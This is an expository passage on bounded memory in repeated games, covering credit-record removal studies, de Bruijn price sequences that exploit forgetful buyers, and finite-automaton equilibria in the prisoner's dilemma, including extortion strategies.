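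This reverses the conclusion drawn from the condition g > kr, that a longer record always deters more cheating. That conclusion depends on buyers refusing anyone with a bad deal on record. In Pei's game, a buyer punishes the seller only if she benefits from doing so, and she can infer little about today's order from one bad deal in a long record. If she could see the sequence of his actions, she would know when the next bad deal was due, and this schedule would fail. Pei also proves only that an equilibrium with regular cheating exists above the cutoff, and buyers and sellers may settle on a better one.

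### Bankruptcies that leave the file after ten years

American credit files are a real record with a fixed length. Federal law requires credit bureaus to remove a personal bankruptcy ten years after the court's decision and other bad marks after seven. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) used this rule to measure what lenders do when they can no longer see a bankruptcy.

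Musto had two sets of files from the credit bureau Experian. One followed 44,000 people with a past bankruptcy and 20,000 without, on nine dates between July 1994 and September 1997. The other followed 100,000 randomly chosen people every month from March 1997 to March 2000. The law sets the date when a bankruptcy is removed from the file, so the timing is unrelated to any change in the person's circumstances. Musto compared people before and after the removal with past bankrupts whose bankruptcies stayed on file over the same year.

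The effect was largest for people who already had fairly good credit scores. On average, those between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the general population before the removal moved past another 19% of the population, and their credit-card limits rose by $1,800. Over the next couple of years, however, former bankrupts ended up with lower scores, more debt and more late payments than their scores before the removal had predicted.

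Lenders had therefore relied on the bankruptcy mark and lost useful information when it was removed. The evidence that borrowers deliberately exploited this is weaker. A person who gets more credit than her finances justify may fall behind without having planned to. Studies that Musto cites link many bankruptcies to medical costs, and people also file after losing a job or getting divorced. He finds some signs that the later decline was larger in states where bankrupts can keep more of their property, which is consistent with borrowers being more calculating.

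Many bankrupts also got new credit before their records were removed. Musto cites 1993 research finding that 16% had a new credit relationship within a year and 53% within five years. If the seller in the simple model still earns s per period while his bad deal is visible, cheating is profitable when g is greater than k(r − s), so the record must last longer to deter him. However, the law restricts only credit bureaus. A lender who lost money in a bankruptcy can apparently keep its own record indefinitely, so a borrower who wanted to cheat again would need a new lender.

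A later study, *Bad Credit, No Problem*, compares people who file for Chapter 13 bankruptcy, which stays on their credit reports for seven years, with people who file for Chapter 7, which stays for ten. Removing the record raised credit scores substantially and increased card debt and mortgage borrowing, but had no measurable effect on employment or earnings. According to the study, the effects on credit and employment differed because lenders rely on credit reports as their main source of information about applicants.

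### Why a market might choose to forget

The simple model assumes that every bad deal is deliberate. Suppose instead that an honest seller has an accident in 5% of periods and that buyers can't tell an accident from cheating. He trades for 20 periods on average before buyers shut him out for k periods. With r = 1 and g = 5, the record must now last at least eight periods to make honesty worthwhile, because honesty no longer guarantees a clean record. With an eight-period record, buyers refuse him about 29% of the time, whereas with a permanent record they would refuse him forever after his first accident.

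Elul and Gottardi (2007), in *Bankruptcy*, study this problem among entrepreneurs who need a new loan for each risky project. Lenders can't see how hard an entrepreneur works or how reliable he is. Forgetting a default weakens his incentive to work before it happens, because failure harms him less, but it can strengthen his incentive afterward, because he again has a good reputation to lose. Elul and Gottardi find that the best law includes some forgetting if entrepreneurs are patient enough and poor effort isn't too wasteful. They also find that the government must impose the rule. No lender would agree to forget, because it could avoid the worst risks by looking at old defaults while its rivals did not.

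Forgetting may do little harm overall. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that removing bankruptcy marks greatly benefits people with a past bankruptcy and reduces total welfare only modestly. But some of the harm falls on people who never defaulted. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* examines the removal of public records from credit reports. Card limits rose by 6% for people whose records were removed, and their card debt rose by as much. Total credit did not change significantly. Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted from those in parts of the market where such records had been common to those in parts where they had been rare.

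## Prices that repeat too slowly for short memories to predict

The buyers in the last section could see only part of a seller's past. Even a buyer who sees every past price can fail to predict the next one if the prices follow a pattern too long for her to work out. Piccione and Rubinstein (2003), in *Modeling the Economic Interaction of Agents with Diverse Abilities*, model two small markets in which everyone observes the same prices but people differ in how many recent prices they can use to predict the next one. A seller can profit from this difference by using a price pattern that one buyer can predict and another cannot.

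### A sequence that looks random through a short window

Take the sequence 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, repeated forever. The table shows which symbol follows each pair, depending on the symbol before the pair.

| Last two symbols | Next symbol if a 0 came before them | Next symbol if a 1 came before them |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent who remembers the last three symbols knows which column applies and predicts perfectly, but one who remembers only two knows just the row. Each of the eight cases comes up once per cycle, so after any pair the next symbol is 0 as often as 1. No rule that uses only the last two symbols can therefore be right more than 50% of the time.

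This is a de Bruijn sequence of order 3. In a de Bruijn sequence of order k with L different symbols, every word of k symbols appears exactly once per cycle, so the cycle has L^k symbols. The last k symbols determine the next one, but the last k − 1 don't help predict it, because every symbol follows them equally often. The price pattern 0, 0, 1, 1 from the first section has order 2. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn wrote about these sequences in 1946, although Camille Flye Sainte-Marie had proved in 1894 that they exist for two symbols. With two symbols there are 2 different cycles of order 3, 16 of order 4 and 2,048 of order 5.

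A cycle must have at least L^k symbols to make an agent's memory of k − 1 symbols completely useless. Every word of k − 1 symbols that occurs in the cycle must be followed at some point by each of the L symbols, so adding symbols one at a time eventually produces every possible word of that length. There are L^(k−1) such words, and each must occur at least L times per cycle. With two symbols, an exploiter therefore has to double the cycle's length for each extra symbol the agent remembers. Against a memory of ten symbols he needs a cycle of 2,048, whereas the fruit trader with a memory of ten swaps was vulnerable to a preference cycle of 12. If the exploiter knows the rule that generates the sequence, he can continue it by remembering only the last k symbols, one more than the agent recalls.

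### A walk that uses every arrow once

De Bruijn sequences exist for every order k and every finite alphabet size L. The proof starts from a graph with one node for each word of k − 1 symbols. Each node has L outgoing arrows, one for each symbol that could come next. Each arrow leads to the word formed by dropping the oldest symbol and adding the new one. For order 3 with two symbols, the nodes are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and there are eight arrows. From 01, adding a 0 leads to 10 and adding a 1 leads to 11.

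Every node has L arrows in and L arrows out, and adding the right symbols leads from any node to any other. Such a graph has a closed walk that uses every arrow exactly once. One way to find it is to start at any node and keep following unused arrows. Each time the walk enters a node other than the starting one, an unused arrow leads out, so the walk can get stuck only where it began. If unused arrows remain, at least one leaves a node the walk has visited. A second walk from that node along unused arrows must return to it for the same reason, and can be inserted into the first as a detour. Adding detours until every arrow is used gives the full walk.

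The symbols added along the walk form the de Bruijn sequence. Starting at 11, for example, the walk

11 → 10 → 00 → 00 → 01 → 10 → 01 → 11 → 11

adds 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The last three symbols identify the arrow just used, which appears only once in the walk, so they also identify the next arrow. The last two symbols identify only the current node. The walk leaves that node twice per cycle, once by each arrow.

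### Selling to a forgetful buyer and a sharp one

Rubinstein retells the seller's problem as a story about two people who each want a service every day. The forgetful buyer values it at 6 and remembers the last three prices. The sharp buyer values it at 4 and remembers the last four. Before seeing the day's price, each must decide whether to make the trip to the seller, which costs them 3. They go if the service is worth at least 3 plus the price they expect, and once there, they buy unless the price is above their value. At the end of the day both learn the price, even if they stayed at home. Serving a buyer costs the seller nothing.

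The scheme requires the buyer with the higher value to have the shorter memory. Piccione and Rubinstein find this plausible because they interpret a buyer's value as the cost of getting the service elsewhere, and a more sophisticated buyer may have better alternatives.

If the seller charges 1 every day, both buyers come and he earns 2. If he charges 3, only the forgetful buyer comes and he earns 3, which is the best he can do with a constant price. Suppose he instead repeats this 16-day de Bruijn sequence of order 4, written with one digit for each day's price:

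5555 1551 1515 1111

The sharp buyer always knows the next price and comes only when it is 1, while the forgetful buyer comes every day. Whatever the last three prices were, a 5 and a 1 are equally likely, so she expects to pay 3. Adding the cost of the trip brings her expected total to 6, which is what the service is worth to her. When the price is 5, she would rather have stayed at home, but she still buys because she has already made the trip and the service is worth more to her than 5.

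| Price | Sharp buyer's gain | Forgetful buyer's gain | Seller's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 (stays at home) | −2 | 5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

A random price would earn the seller less. If the seller tossed a coin each day to choose between 5 and 1, the forgetful buyer would still come, but the sharp buyer would also expect a price of 3 and stay at home, so the seller would earn an average of 3.

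Variable prices also fail if the buyer with the higher value remembers at least as much as the other buyer. On days when the buyer with value 4 makes the trip, he expects a price of at most 1. His expectations are right on average, so on those days the seller averages at most 2 a day from the two buyers together. On the remaining days the seller can earn only from the buyer with value 6. She sees everything he sees, and never makes the trip when she expects a price above 3. The seller therefore averages at most 3 a day overall, which he can get by charging 3 every day.

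### Where the extra profit comes from

The seller's extra half unit per day leaves the forgetful buyer no worse off. She loses 2 on half the days and gains 2 on the other half, so she averages zero, just as she would at a constant price of 3. The sharp buyer also averages zero under both policies. At a constant price of 3, he never uses the service, although it is worth 1 more to him than the trip costs. The varying prices bring him in every other day, and the seller keeps the value this creates.

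No price pattern can make the forgetful buyer lose on average as long as she knows how often each price follows each three-price history. After any history she can stay at home and get zero, so she goes only if she expects to do at least as well. The fruit trader had no such protection, because she judged each swap separately. The forgetful buyer's running total falls to as low as -10 during the 16 days and then returns to zero. If she stopped dealing with the seller after losing 10, she would be leaving someone who costs her nothing over a full cycle.

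Her short memory may still keep her from gaining, but a longer one would help only while the seller underestimated it. If she remembered one more price and the seller kept his pattern, she could come only on cheap days and gain an average of 1 per day. Once he knew that her memory matched the sharp buyer's, he would do best to charge 3 every day, and her gain would return to zero.

### A higher price, charged less often

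The seller can earn more by raising the high price to 6 and charging it on only 40% of days. The forgetful buyer still expects to pay 3, because 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. The seller earns 6 on the expensive days and 2 on the cheap ones, for an average of 3.6. He can't raise the high price further, because above 6 she would go home without buying.

For this to work, the high price must have a 40% chance after every history she can remember. Piccione and Rubinstein get such frequencies from an ordinary de Bruijn sequence with extra symbols. The seller arranges five symbols in a de Bruijn sequence, then replaces two of them with the price 6 and the other three with the price 1. Each symbol follows any short word equally often, so the price 6 follows it two times in five. The same method gives any frequencies that are positive fractions.

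The sharp buyer may need a much longer memory to follow the new pattern, because he sees only the prices and not which of the five symbols produced them. If the forgetful buyer remembers just one price, the five-symbol sequence repeats every 25 days. The last four prices can form only 16 different sequences, so the sharp buyer must remember at least five prices to tell all 25 days apart. If the prices were equally frequent, remembering two would be enough. Piccione and Rubinstein give no general formula for how much memory he needs, and they don't claim that their original 5-and-1 pattern is the best available.

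Both schemes also depend on the seller keeping to his plan, and the model assumes that he commits to the whole price sequence in advance. On a cheap day, both buyers have already paid for the trip, so if he charged them 4 instead of 1, both would still buy and he would earn 8 instead of 2. Without that commitment, the sharp buyer would have little reason to trust his own prediction of a low price.

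### How long the pattern takes to learn

Buyers in the model already know how often each price follows each history they can remember. A buyer who had to learn this by watching would need a full cycle to see every history. That takes 16 days for a pattern of order 4, nearly three years for order 10 and about 2,900 years for order 20. Until the sharp buyer has learned the pattern, he may expect the average price of 3 and stay at home. The seller then earns 3 a day, the same as with the best constant price. Since the seller gains nothing from the pattern until the sharp buyer learns it, he has good reason to use the shortest one that the forgetful buyer can't follow.

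*Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) uses a de Bruijn sequence to prove a related limit on learning in repeated games. A learner with A actions plays T rounds against an opponent with B actions, whose behaviour depends on the last m rounds. The proof constructs an opponent that moves to the next symbol of a de Bruijn sequence with probability one half. If A is at least 2 and B at least 3, the amount by which the learner falls short of what it could have earned must, in the worst case, grow at least in proportion to

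√(A^(m−1) B^(m−1) T) / m.

With A = 2 and B = 3, each additional round in the opponent's memory can multiply by nearly six the number of rounds needed to reach a given average shortfall. Even an agent with enough memory to follow a pattern may therefore lose heavily while learning which parts of the history matter.

### A market that fluctuates without a manipulator

In the second market of Piccione and Rubinstein, a producer with a longer memory still profits, even though nobody tries to confuse anyone. Three producers can each make one unit of a good per period. One produces for free and will sell for 8 or more. The other two, one forgetful and one sharp, must each hire a worker for 10 before they know the price. A single consumer, who also supplies the labour, has 12 in money each period and wants up to two units. The model also works for any other wage above 6 if the other amounts change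 with it.

If the price never changes, neither of the producers who hire workers can make a profit. Below 10 they would lose money, and above 10 all three producers would sell, but the consumer wants only two units. Suppose instead that the price switches between 11 and 8 in a de Bruijn sequence one order too high for the forgetful producer to predict. He expects an average price of 9.5, less than the wage of 10, so he never hires. The sharp producer hires only when the price will be 11, earning 1 in half the periods.

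Supply and demand match at both prices. When the price is 11, the consumer earns 10 in wages and has 22, exactly enough for the two units on sale. When it is 8, only the free producer is selling, and the consumer earns no wages, so he can afford only one unit with his 12. The sharp producer's profit depends on his rival's short memory. If both could predict the high price, three units would be on sale and the market would not clear. Piccione and Rubinstein claim only that such fluctuations are possible, not that real economies work this way.

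### An agent's own guesses as extra memory

So far, each agent has predicted the next price from past prices alone. An agent that also remembers its own past guesses can do much better, even though those guesses have no effect on the prices. Piccione and Rubinstein show this with a game in which the agent tries to guess each symbol of a fixed sequence.

An agent that remembers only one round of the earlier sequence 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 is right half the time if it predicts from the last symbol. If it instead reverses its own last guess, starting with 0, it guesses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and is right in six of the eight rounds, or 75%. Its alternating guesses track whether a round is odd or even, which it can't tell from the last symbol alone. This helps because three of the four odd rounds contain a 0 and three of the four even rounds contain a 1.

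The same rule is right only 25% of the time if the agent starts with 1. An agent that remembers only one round can't keep score to discover that it started wrongly. Even when the rule succeeds, the agent might wrongly conclude that its guesses influence the sequence, because the next symbol is usually 1 after it guesses 0 and usually 0 after it guesses 1.

An exploiter who expects this trick can choose a sequence that defeats it. The order-4 sequence 0000 1011 1101 0011 has as many 0s as 1s in its odd rounds, and also in its even rounds, so an agent that uses only its own last guess can't beat 50% against it.

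An agent that remembers its last three guesses can use them to keep track of its place in a cycle longer than three rounds. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, the agent repeats the guesses 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 against the order-4 sequence 0000 1001 1010 1111. It is right in 12 of 16 rounds, while no rule that uses only the last three symbols of the sequence can be right in more than 8.

This sequence is also the seller's price pattern, with 0 for a price of 5 and 1 for a price of 1. If the forgetful buyer used the eight-step clock and went only when she guessed the price would be 1, she would go on half the days, pay an average of 2, and gain 0.5 per day instead of zero. The seller would average 1 from her and 0.5 from the sharp buyer, only half of what he could earn with a constant price. His scheme therefore relies on the forgetful buyer both forgetting old prices and ignoring her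 own past decisions.

### Mistakes that store information

An agent that remembers the last three symbols and its last three guesses can do even better. The table shows one cycle of an order-4 sequence and such an agent's guesses.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
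| Guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent is wrong only in rounds 5 and 10, so its success rate is 7/8. Its mistakes help it in the rounds that follow. The last three symbols are 0, 0, 1 before both round 6 and round 14, but the next symbol is 1 in round 6 and 0 in round 14. The agent can tell the two apart because its last three guesses are 0, 0, 0 before round 6 and 0, 0, 1 before round 14. It remembers the wrong guess in round 5 for three rounds and can use it to tell where it is in the cycle. This illustrates Aumann and Sorin's point that an agent can store information in its own moves, although here the agent has to guess wrong once for each piece of information it stores.

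Piccione and Rubinstein also report a success rate of 7/8, but for the sequence in the previous example. No single rule of this kind could produce the guesses they print for it, because the agent guesses 1 in one place and 0 in another when the last three symbols and the last three guesses are both 1, 1, 0. No rule with this memory reaches 7/8 against that sequence, so it matters which sequence of a given order the exploiter chooses.

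The general limit on the agent's success still holds. Suppose the agent remembers the last k symbols and its last k guesses, and faces a two-symbol de Bruijn sequence of order k + 1. Every word of k symbols is followed by 0 at one place in the cycle and by 1 at another. If the agent guessed all k symbols of the word correctly at both places, its memory would be the same each time, so it would make the same next guess and be wrong at one of them. So for each word, the agent can guess all k + 1 symbols correctly at no more than one of the two places.

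It follows that at least half of all stretches of k + 1 consecutive rounds contain a mistake. A single mistake belongs to only k + 1 such stretches, so the share of rounds in which the agent is wrong must be at least

1 / (2(k + 1)).

With k = 3 this is 1/8, so no agent with this memory can beat the one in the table. The highest possible success rate is 75% for k = 1, about 95.5% for k = 10 and about 99.5% for k = 100. An agent that remembers only the k symbols stays at 50% in every case. These figures apply to a sequence one order beyond the agent's window, but the exploiter can use a longer one. Results by Neyman imply that a long enough fixed sequence can make every machine of a given size wrong almost half the time.

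## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with costly or limited memory

The price patterns in the last section continued regardless of what the buyers did. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player's moves can depend on the other's, so limiting one player's memory can change how the other wants to play. Capping memory can make cooperation possible, but a small charge for using memory can make cooperation break down. Sometimes extra memory does not increase a player's payoff.

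The payoffs below are the ones researchers use most often. They match the earlier version except that a lone defector earns 5 instead of 4.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

### When every state costs a little

In Rubinstein's 1986 model, each player chooses a machine to play an infinitely repeated game. The player pays a fee in every period for each of the machine's states, including states it never enters. The fee is so small that it affects the choice only between machines with the same average payoff, where the player prefers the one with fewer states.

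Suppose both players start with tit for tat. The machines cooperate in every round and earn 3 each, so neither ever enters the state in which it defects. Player 1 can therefore remove that state and save the fee for it. The remaining one-state machine always cooperates and still earns 3. But because it cannot punish defection, player 2 switches to a machine that always defects, which earns 5 and leaves player 1 with 0. Player 1's best reply is to defect as well, and both end up with 1. Even a very small fee for each state can therefore lower both players' payoffs from 3 to 1 per round.

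Grim trigger fails in the same way, because a threat that works is never carried out, so keeping it in memory seems wasteful. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay without regular use. A language-model agent faces a similar risk when a summary of its history leaves out a warning it hasn't needed lately.

### Machines with no idle states

Rubinstein looks for pairs of machines that neither player would want to change at any point in the game. Each machine must therefore keep returning to every one of its states. He also proves two facts about the cycle that play eventually settles into.

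Neither machine repeats a state within a cycle. If player 1's machine returned to a state partway through, player 2 could split the cycle there and repeat only the better part, as the cheating seller could with his loops. Even if both parts had the same average payoff, player 2 would need fewer states to repeat just one of them.

The two machines also change their actions at the same time. If player 1 switched actions while player 2 repeated its own, player 2 could use a single state for both rounds and leave that state after seeing player 1 switch.

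A cycle can therefore contain only rounds in which both players do the same thing, or only rounds in which one cooperates and the other defects. If both players always do the same thing, the cycle can't include any cooperation. In a cycle that mixes mutual cooperation with mutual defection, a player's prospects are worst at the end of some run of cooperation, just before mutual defection resumes. If the player defects in the last round of that run, it earns 5 instead of 3. The opponent has no spare state for punishing it, so it can only jump to another point in the cycle, where the player's prospects are at least as good. If the cycle contains only cooperation, every point in it offers the same prospects, so the opponent can't punish a defection by jumping.

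That leaves permanent defection and taking turns. The machine below takes turns, with one player starting in the taking state and the other in the giving state.

| State | Action | Next state after C | Next state after D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking | D | Giving | Taking |
| Giving | C | Taking | Taking |

Each player earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5. If the giver defects out of turn, the taker stays in its taking state and keeps defecting until the giver cooperates. Neither player can use fewer states by dropping the punishment, because the state that punishes also collects the 5. Rubinstein's construction also allows unequal turns, as long as both players average more than they would from mutual defection, which with these payoffs means each must collect the 5 in more than a fifth of the rounds.

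### Punishing first and cooperating later

Cooperation can return if the players can't change their machines after choosing them. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, study this version for symmetric games with two actions. They find that every equilibrium payoff still lies on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table, and equilibria always reach payoffs on the "main" diagonal. In the prisoner's dilemma, this diagonal contains mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

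The players can keep a punishment by using it at the start. Suppose each machine opens with two rounds of defection and then cooperates. It restarts the opening if the opponent cooperates during it or defects afterward. Two such machines pass through their punishing states once and then earn 3 in every later round. Neither player can drop a state, because a machine with two states can't get through the opening and then cooperate.

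With these payoffs, the opening has to last two rounds. A one-state machine that always defects would then earn 5, 1 and 1 in a repeating cycle, an average of about 2.33. If the opening lasted only one round, the same machine would alternate between 5 and 1 and average 3, matching the payoff from cooperation with only one state.

After the opening, however, the punishing states are unused again, so players who could still change their machines would remove them. The choice between the two models depends on whether an agent can remove states from its machine after the game has begun.

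A safeguard can also survive because the agent sometimes needs it. Suppose a share ε of opponents always defect and the rest play tit for tat. Against the defectors, tit for tat earns 1 per round in the long run, while a machine that always cooperates earns 0. The hostile state therefore adds ε per round on average, and is worth keeping whenever its fee is less than ε. Randomness in the players' own choices can have a similar effect. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that when memory is costly but players can choose their machines at random, equilibrium payoffs are not restricted in the way Rubinstein and Abreu found.

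### Machines that can't count to the last round

Rubinstein's game never ends. If the players instead know that it will last T rounds and have unlimited memory, they never cooperate in equilibrium. Defecting in round T has no later consequences, so both defect. Nothing they do in round T − 1 can then affect round T, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that capping the size of the players' machines can allow cooperation in equilibrium. Players in his model lose nothing by using more states, up to the cap, so they have no reason to drop a punishment they never use.

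In a game of 100 rounds where each machine has at most 99 states, two machines that play grim trigger earn 300 points each. A player who cooperated for 99 rounds and defected in the last would earn 302. But while the opponent keeps cooperating, its move is the same every round, so a machine can keep count only by entering a new state each time. With 99 states, if it defects at all, it must do so by round 99. If it defects in round 99, it earns 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. Each round earlier lowers its total by another 2 points. Neither player can therefore gain by defecting, and both average 3 points per round instead of 1.

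Players can sustain cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma even if only one of them is unable to count the rounds. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds. The agent has at most 97 states and plays grim trigger, while the exploiter has 100 states, cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last. The exploiter averages 3.02 and the agent 2.97. The agent can't do better by defecting first, because it would have to do so by round 97, and would then earn at most 296 points instead of 297. The agent's short memory lets the exploiter earn 2 points more over the whole game than if both had always cooperated. But if the agent could count as well as the exploiter, both would average 1.

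Neyman's theorem also covers much larger machines. For any whole number k, if T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium brings both players within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. Aumann and Sorin give the example of a million states for a game of 100 rounds.

Machines of that size have more than enough states to count to 100, so the players need a way to use up those states. They can open with randomly chosen messages, encoded in their moves, and then follow a pattern of play that depends on the messages. A machine needs states for every message it might have to answer, so if there are enough possible messages, it has too few states left to count the rounds. The messages and patterns include some defections, so the players fall slightly short of full cooperation.

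In his later survey, Neyman gives a condition on the smaller machine alone. The result holds if that machine's size grows without bound as T grows, but more slowly than any exponential function of T. Once both machines are exponentially large, the limit on their size stops mattering. A machine with 2^T − 1 states has one for every sequence of moves it might have seen before any round, so it can carry out any strategy in the prisoner's dilemma. For 100 rounds, that is about 10^30 states. Even with smaller machines, cooperation is only one possible outcome, because two machines that always defect are still in equilibrium.

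### Opponents who forget a grievance

Aumann and Sorin wanted a model in which players would have to cooperate in the end. The first hint came in 1978, when Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with help from Jonathan Cave, studied the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with players who see only the opponent's last move. Each player then has eight strategies, because there are two options each for the opening move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection. The researchers removed every strategy that never did better than some other strategy and sometimes did worse, then repeated the process on those that were left. Only tit for tat survived. They found this by calculation alone and had no explanation for it.

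Aumann and Sorin's theorem applies to games with common interests, in which one outcome is better for both players than any other, so it doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma. Even in these games, players can get stuck at a worse outcome. If both earn 2 when they both choose the first option, 1 when they both choose the second and 0 when they differ, then both choosing the second is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone.

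Aumann and Sorin add a small doubt to the repeated version of such a game. Each player thinks the other is almost certainly rational, but might be following a fixed rule that recalls only the last k moves. The possible rules include repeating any single action forever. If the doubt is small enough and the game long enough, every equilibrium in which the players don't randomise gives both nearly the best payoff.

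If the players were stuck at a poor outcome, one of them could keep playing its part of the best outcome, as if it followed a fixed rule of doing nothing else. The other would try to work out which rule it faced, and would then play its own part of that outcome.

This works only if the second player is willing to experiment. Grim trigger is a small machine, but it punishes a single trial defection forever, whereas a rule with short recall soon forgets it. Aumann and Sorin therefore find that recall itself has to be short, and that keeping the possible machines small isn't enough.

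### Simple machines that make demands

A limited player can also gain at a stronger player's expense. In *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) study a player with unlimited memory facing one who must use a connected machine, one that the right moves can lead from any state to any other. The unlimited player can recover from any mistake against such a machine, so it can explore the machine and then settle into the best available cycle. It therefore has a strategy that is best against every connected machine. The limited player knows this and can choose a machine to which the best reply favors the limited player.

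A four-state machine can do this with the payoffs above. It cooperates for one round and then defects until the opponent has paid by cooperating. The price is one round of cooperation if the opponent cooperated in the free round, and three rounds if it defected. The opponent has three main options:

| Opponent's behaviour | Opponent's payoffs | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3, 0 | 1.50 |
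| Defects in the free round, then pays | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Refuses to pay | 1, 1, 1, … | 1.00 |

The unlimited player's best reply is to cooperate in every round. The machine then alternates between earning 3 and 5, an average of 4, which is more than it would get from mutual cooperation. An opponent willing to accept 1 in every round rather than cooperate on these terms might get better ones, but the unlimited player can't credibly threaten to do this if everyone expects it to choose its best reply.

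The advantage disappears in zero-sum games, where the machine has nothing to offer in return. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* proves that in these games the unlimited player can hold any finite machine to the lowest payoff it can secure for itself. The next section covers how much memory this takes.

Press and Dyson (2012) found in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player who remembers only one round can make similar demands by randomising its moves. In one of their examples, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being cheated, 7/26 after cheating the opponent, and 0 after mutual defection. Whatever the opponent does, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it about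 1.91 and the extortioner about 3.73.

Press and Dyson point out that an opponent who expects the extortioner to respond can refuse and hope for a fairer split. Extortion also does badly when two extortioners meet, because if each player's gain over 1 must be three times the other's, both gains are zero. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) reports that extortion fails in all but very small evolving populations, while strategies do well if they punish defection only mildly.

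### A one-round stand-in for a longer memory

The theorem of Levínský and colleagues concerned an exploiter's best replies to a fixed rule. Press and Dyson showed how to replace any strategy the exploiter might use, whether or not it is a best reply, with one that recalls no more than the agent does and earns just as much.

Let H₀ be the recent history that both players remember and H₁ the older history that only the exploiter remembers. The exploiter's chance of making move y may depend on both. The stand-in uses the average of these chances over all the older histories, weighted by how often each one occurs together with the recent history:

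P(y | H₀) = sum over H₁ of P(y | H₀, H₁) × P(H₁ | H₀).

The agent can't see H₁, so given H₀, its next move doesn't depend on H₁. Each pair of moves therefore follows H₀ equally often whether the agent faces the original exploiter or the stand-in. Long-run scores depend only on how often each pair of moves occurs, so both players' scores stay the same.

Suppose the exploiter repeats C, C, C, D against tit for tat. Mutual cooperation occurs twice in each cycle, and the exploiter cooperates after the first time and defects after the second, so it needs to remember two rounds. The stand-in therefore defects half the time after mutual cooperation and cooperates after anything else. Both players average 2.75 per round, whether tit for tat faces the original exploiter or the stand-in.

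The argument assumes that the players repeat the same game indefinitely and that the agent never changes its rule. The exploiter must also be able to randomise in every round. To build the stand-in, it has to play or simulate the game long enough to find out how often each older history occurs.

This result can help an agent with a short memory, because it needs to check its rule only against opponents who remember no more than it does. For example, an agent might always cooperate after the opponent cooperates and forgive a defection with probability q. An opponent then averages 3 per round by always cooperating, 1 + 4q by always defecting, and (5 + 3q)/2 by alternating between the two. When q is at most one third, always cooperating earns at least as much as either alternative, so no opponent can gain by defecting, however much it remembers. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*,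 Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) extend this kind of analysis to agents that react to the opponent's last n moves. They identify which of these agents both never defect first and make full cooperation the opponent's best reply.

### When the exploiter doesn't know whom it is facing

The stand-in matches a longer memory against one particular agent. A different agent may require a different stand-in, so a longer memory can still help an exploiter that doesn't know which rule its opponent follows.

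Suppose the exploiter is equally likely to meet an agent that always cooperates or the turn-taking machine, which starts in its giving state. The exploiter should always defect against the cooperator, for an average of 5 points per round. It should defect against the machine when the machine gives and cooperate when the machine takes, for an average of 2.5. After a round in which only the exploiter defected, it should therefore defect again against the cooperator but cooperate with the machine. It can't tell them apart if it remembers only that round. Its best one-round rule is to defect again, which earns 5 against the cooperator but only 2 against the machine, or 3.5 on average. If it uses one more bit of memory to record whether the agent has ever defected, it averages 3.75, a gain of 0.25 points per round.

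Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, tested this by computer. In each of 152 trials, they generated two random opponents that remembered only the previous round, then searched for the best single strategy with the same memory to use against both. They compared it with the best version they could find of Gambler, a strategy that also uses the opponent's first two moves. Gambler did at least as well in every trial and often did better. The opening moves can help it tell the two opponents apart, much as a remembered defection does in the example above.

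In an evolving population, a one-round stand-in for a long-memory rival can fail even if everyone knows everyone else's rule. Stewart and Plotkin note that a strategy's success in such a population also depends on how its rivals score against copies of themselves. The stand-in gets the same score as the rival it replaces against one particular agent, but it can score differently against copies of itself.

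## How much more memory an opponent needs to predict a bounded agent

In matching pennies, the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A deterministic agent can protect itself only by choosing its rule at random before play begins. It then averages 0 against an exploiter that can only guess and −1 against one that predicts every move. Its average within this range depends on how much more memory the exploiter has.

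The problem dates from the early 1950s, when engineers were playing noughts and crosses on SEAC, an early American computer. Alan Hoffman wondered what game theorists would think of a fair game that becomes unfair because the players' programs have limits. Neyman recalls that conversations with Hoffman in 1983 prompted him to pose the problem for machines. Neyman's student Ben-Porath solved it in a master's thesis.

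### Working through every possible machine

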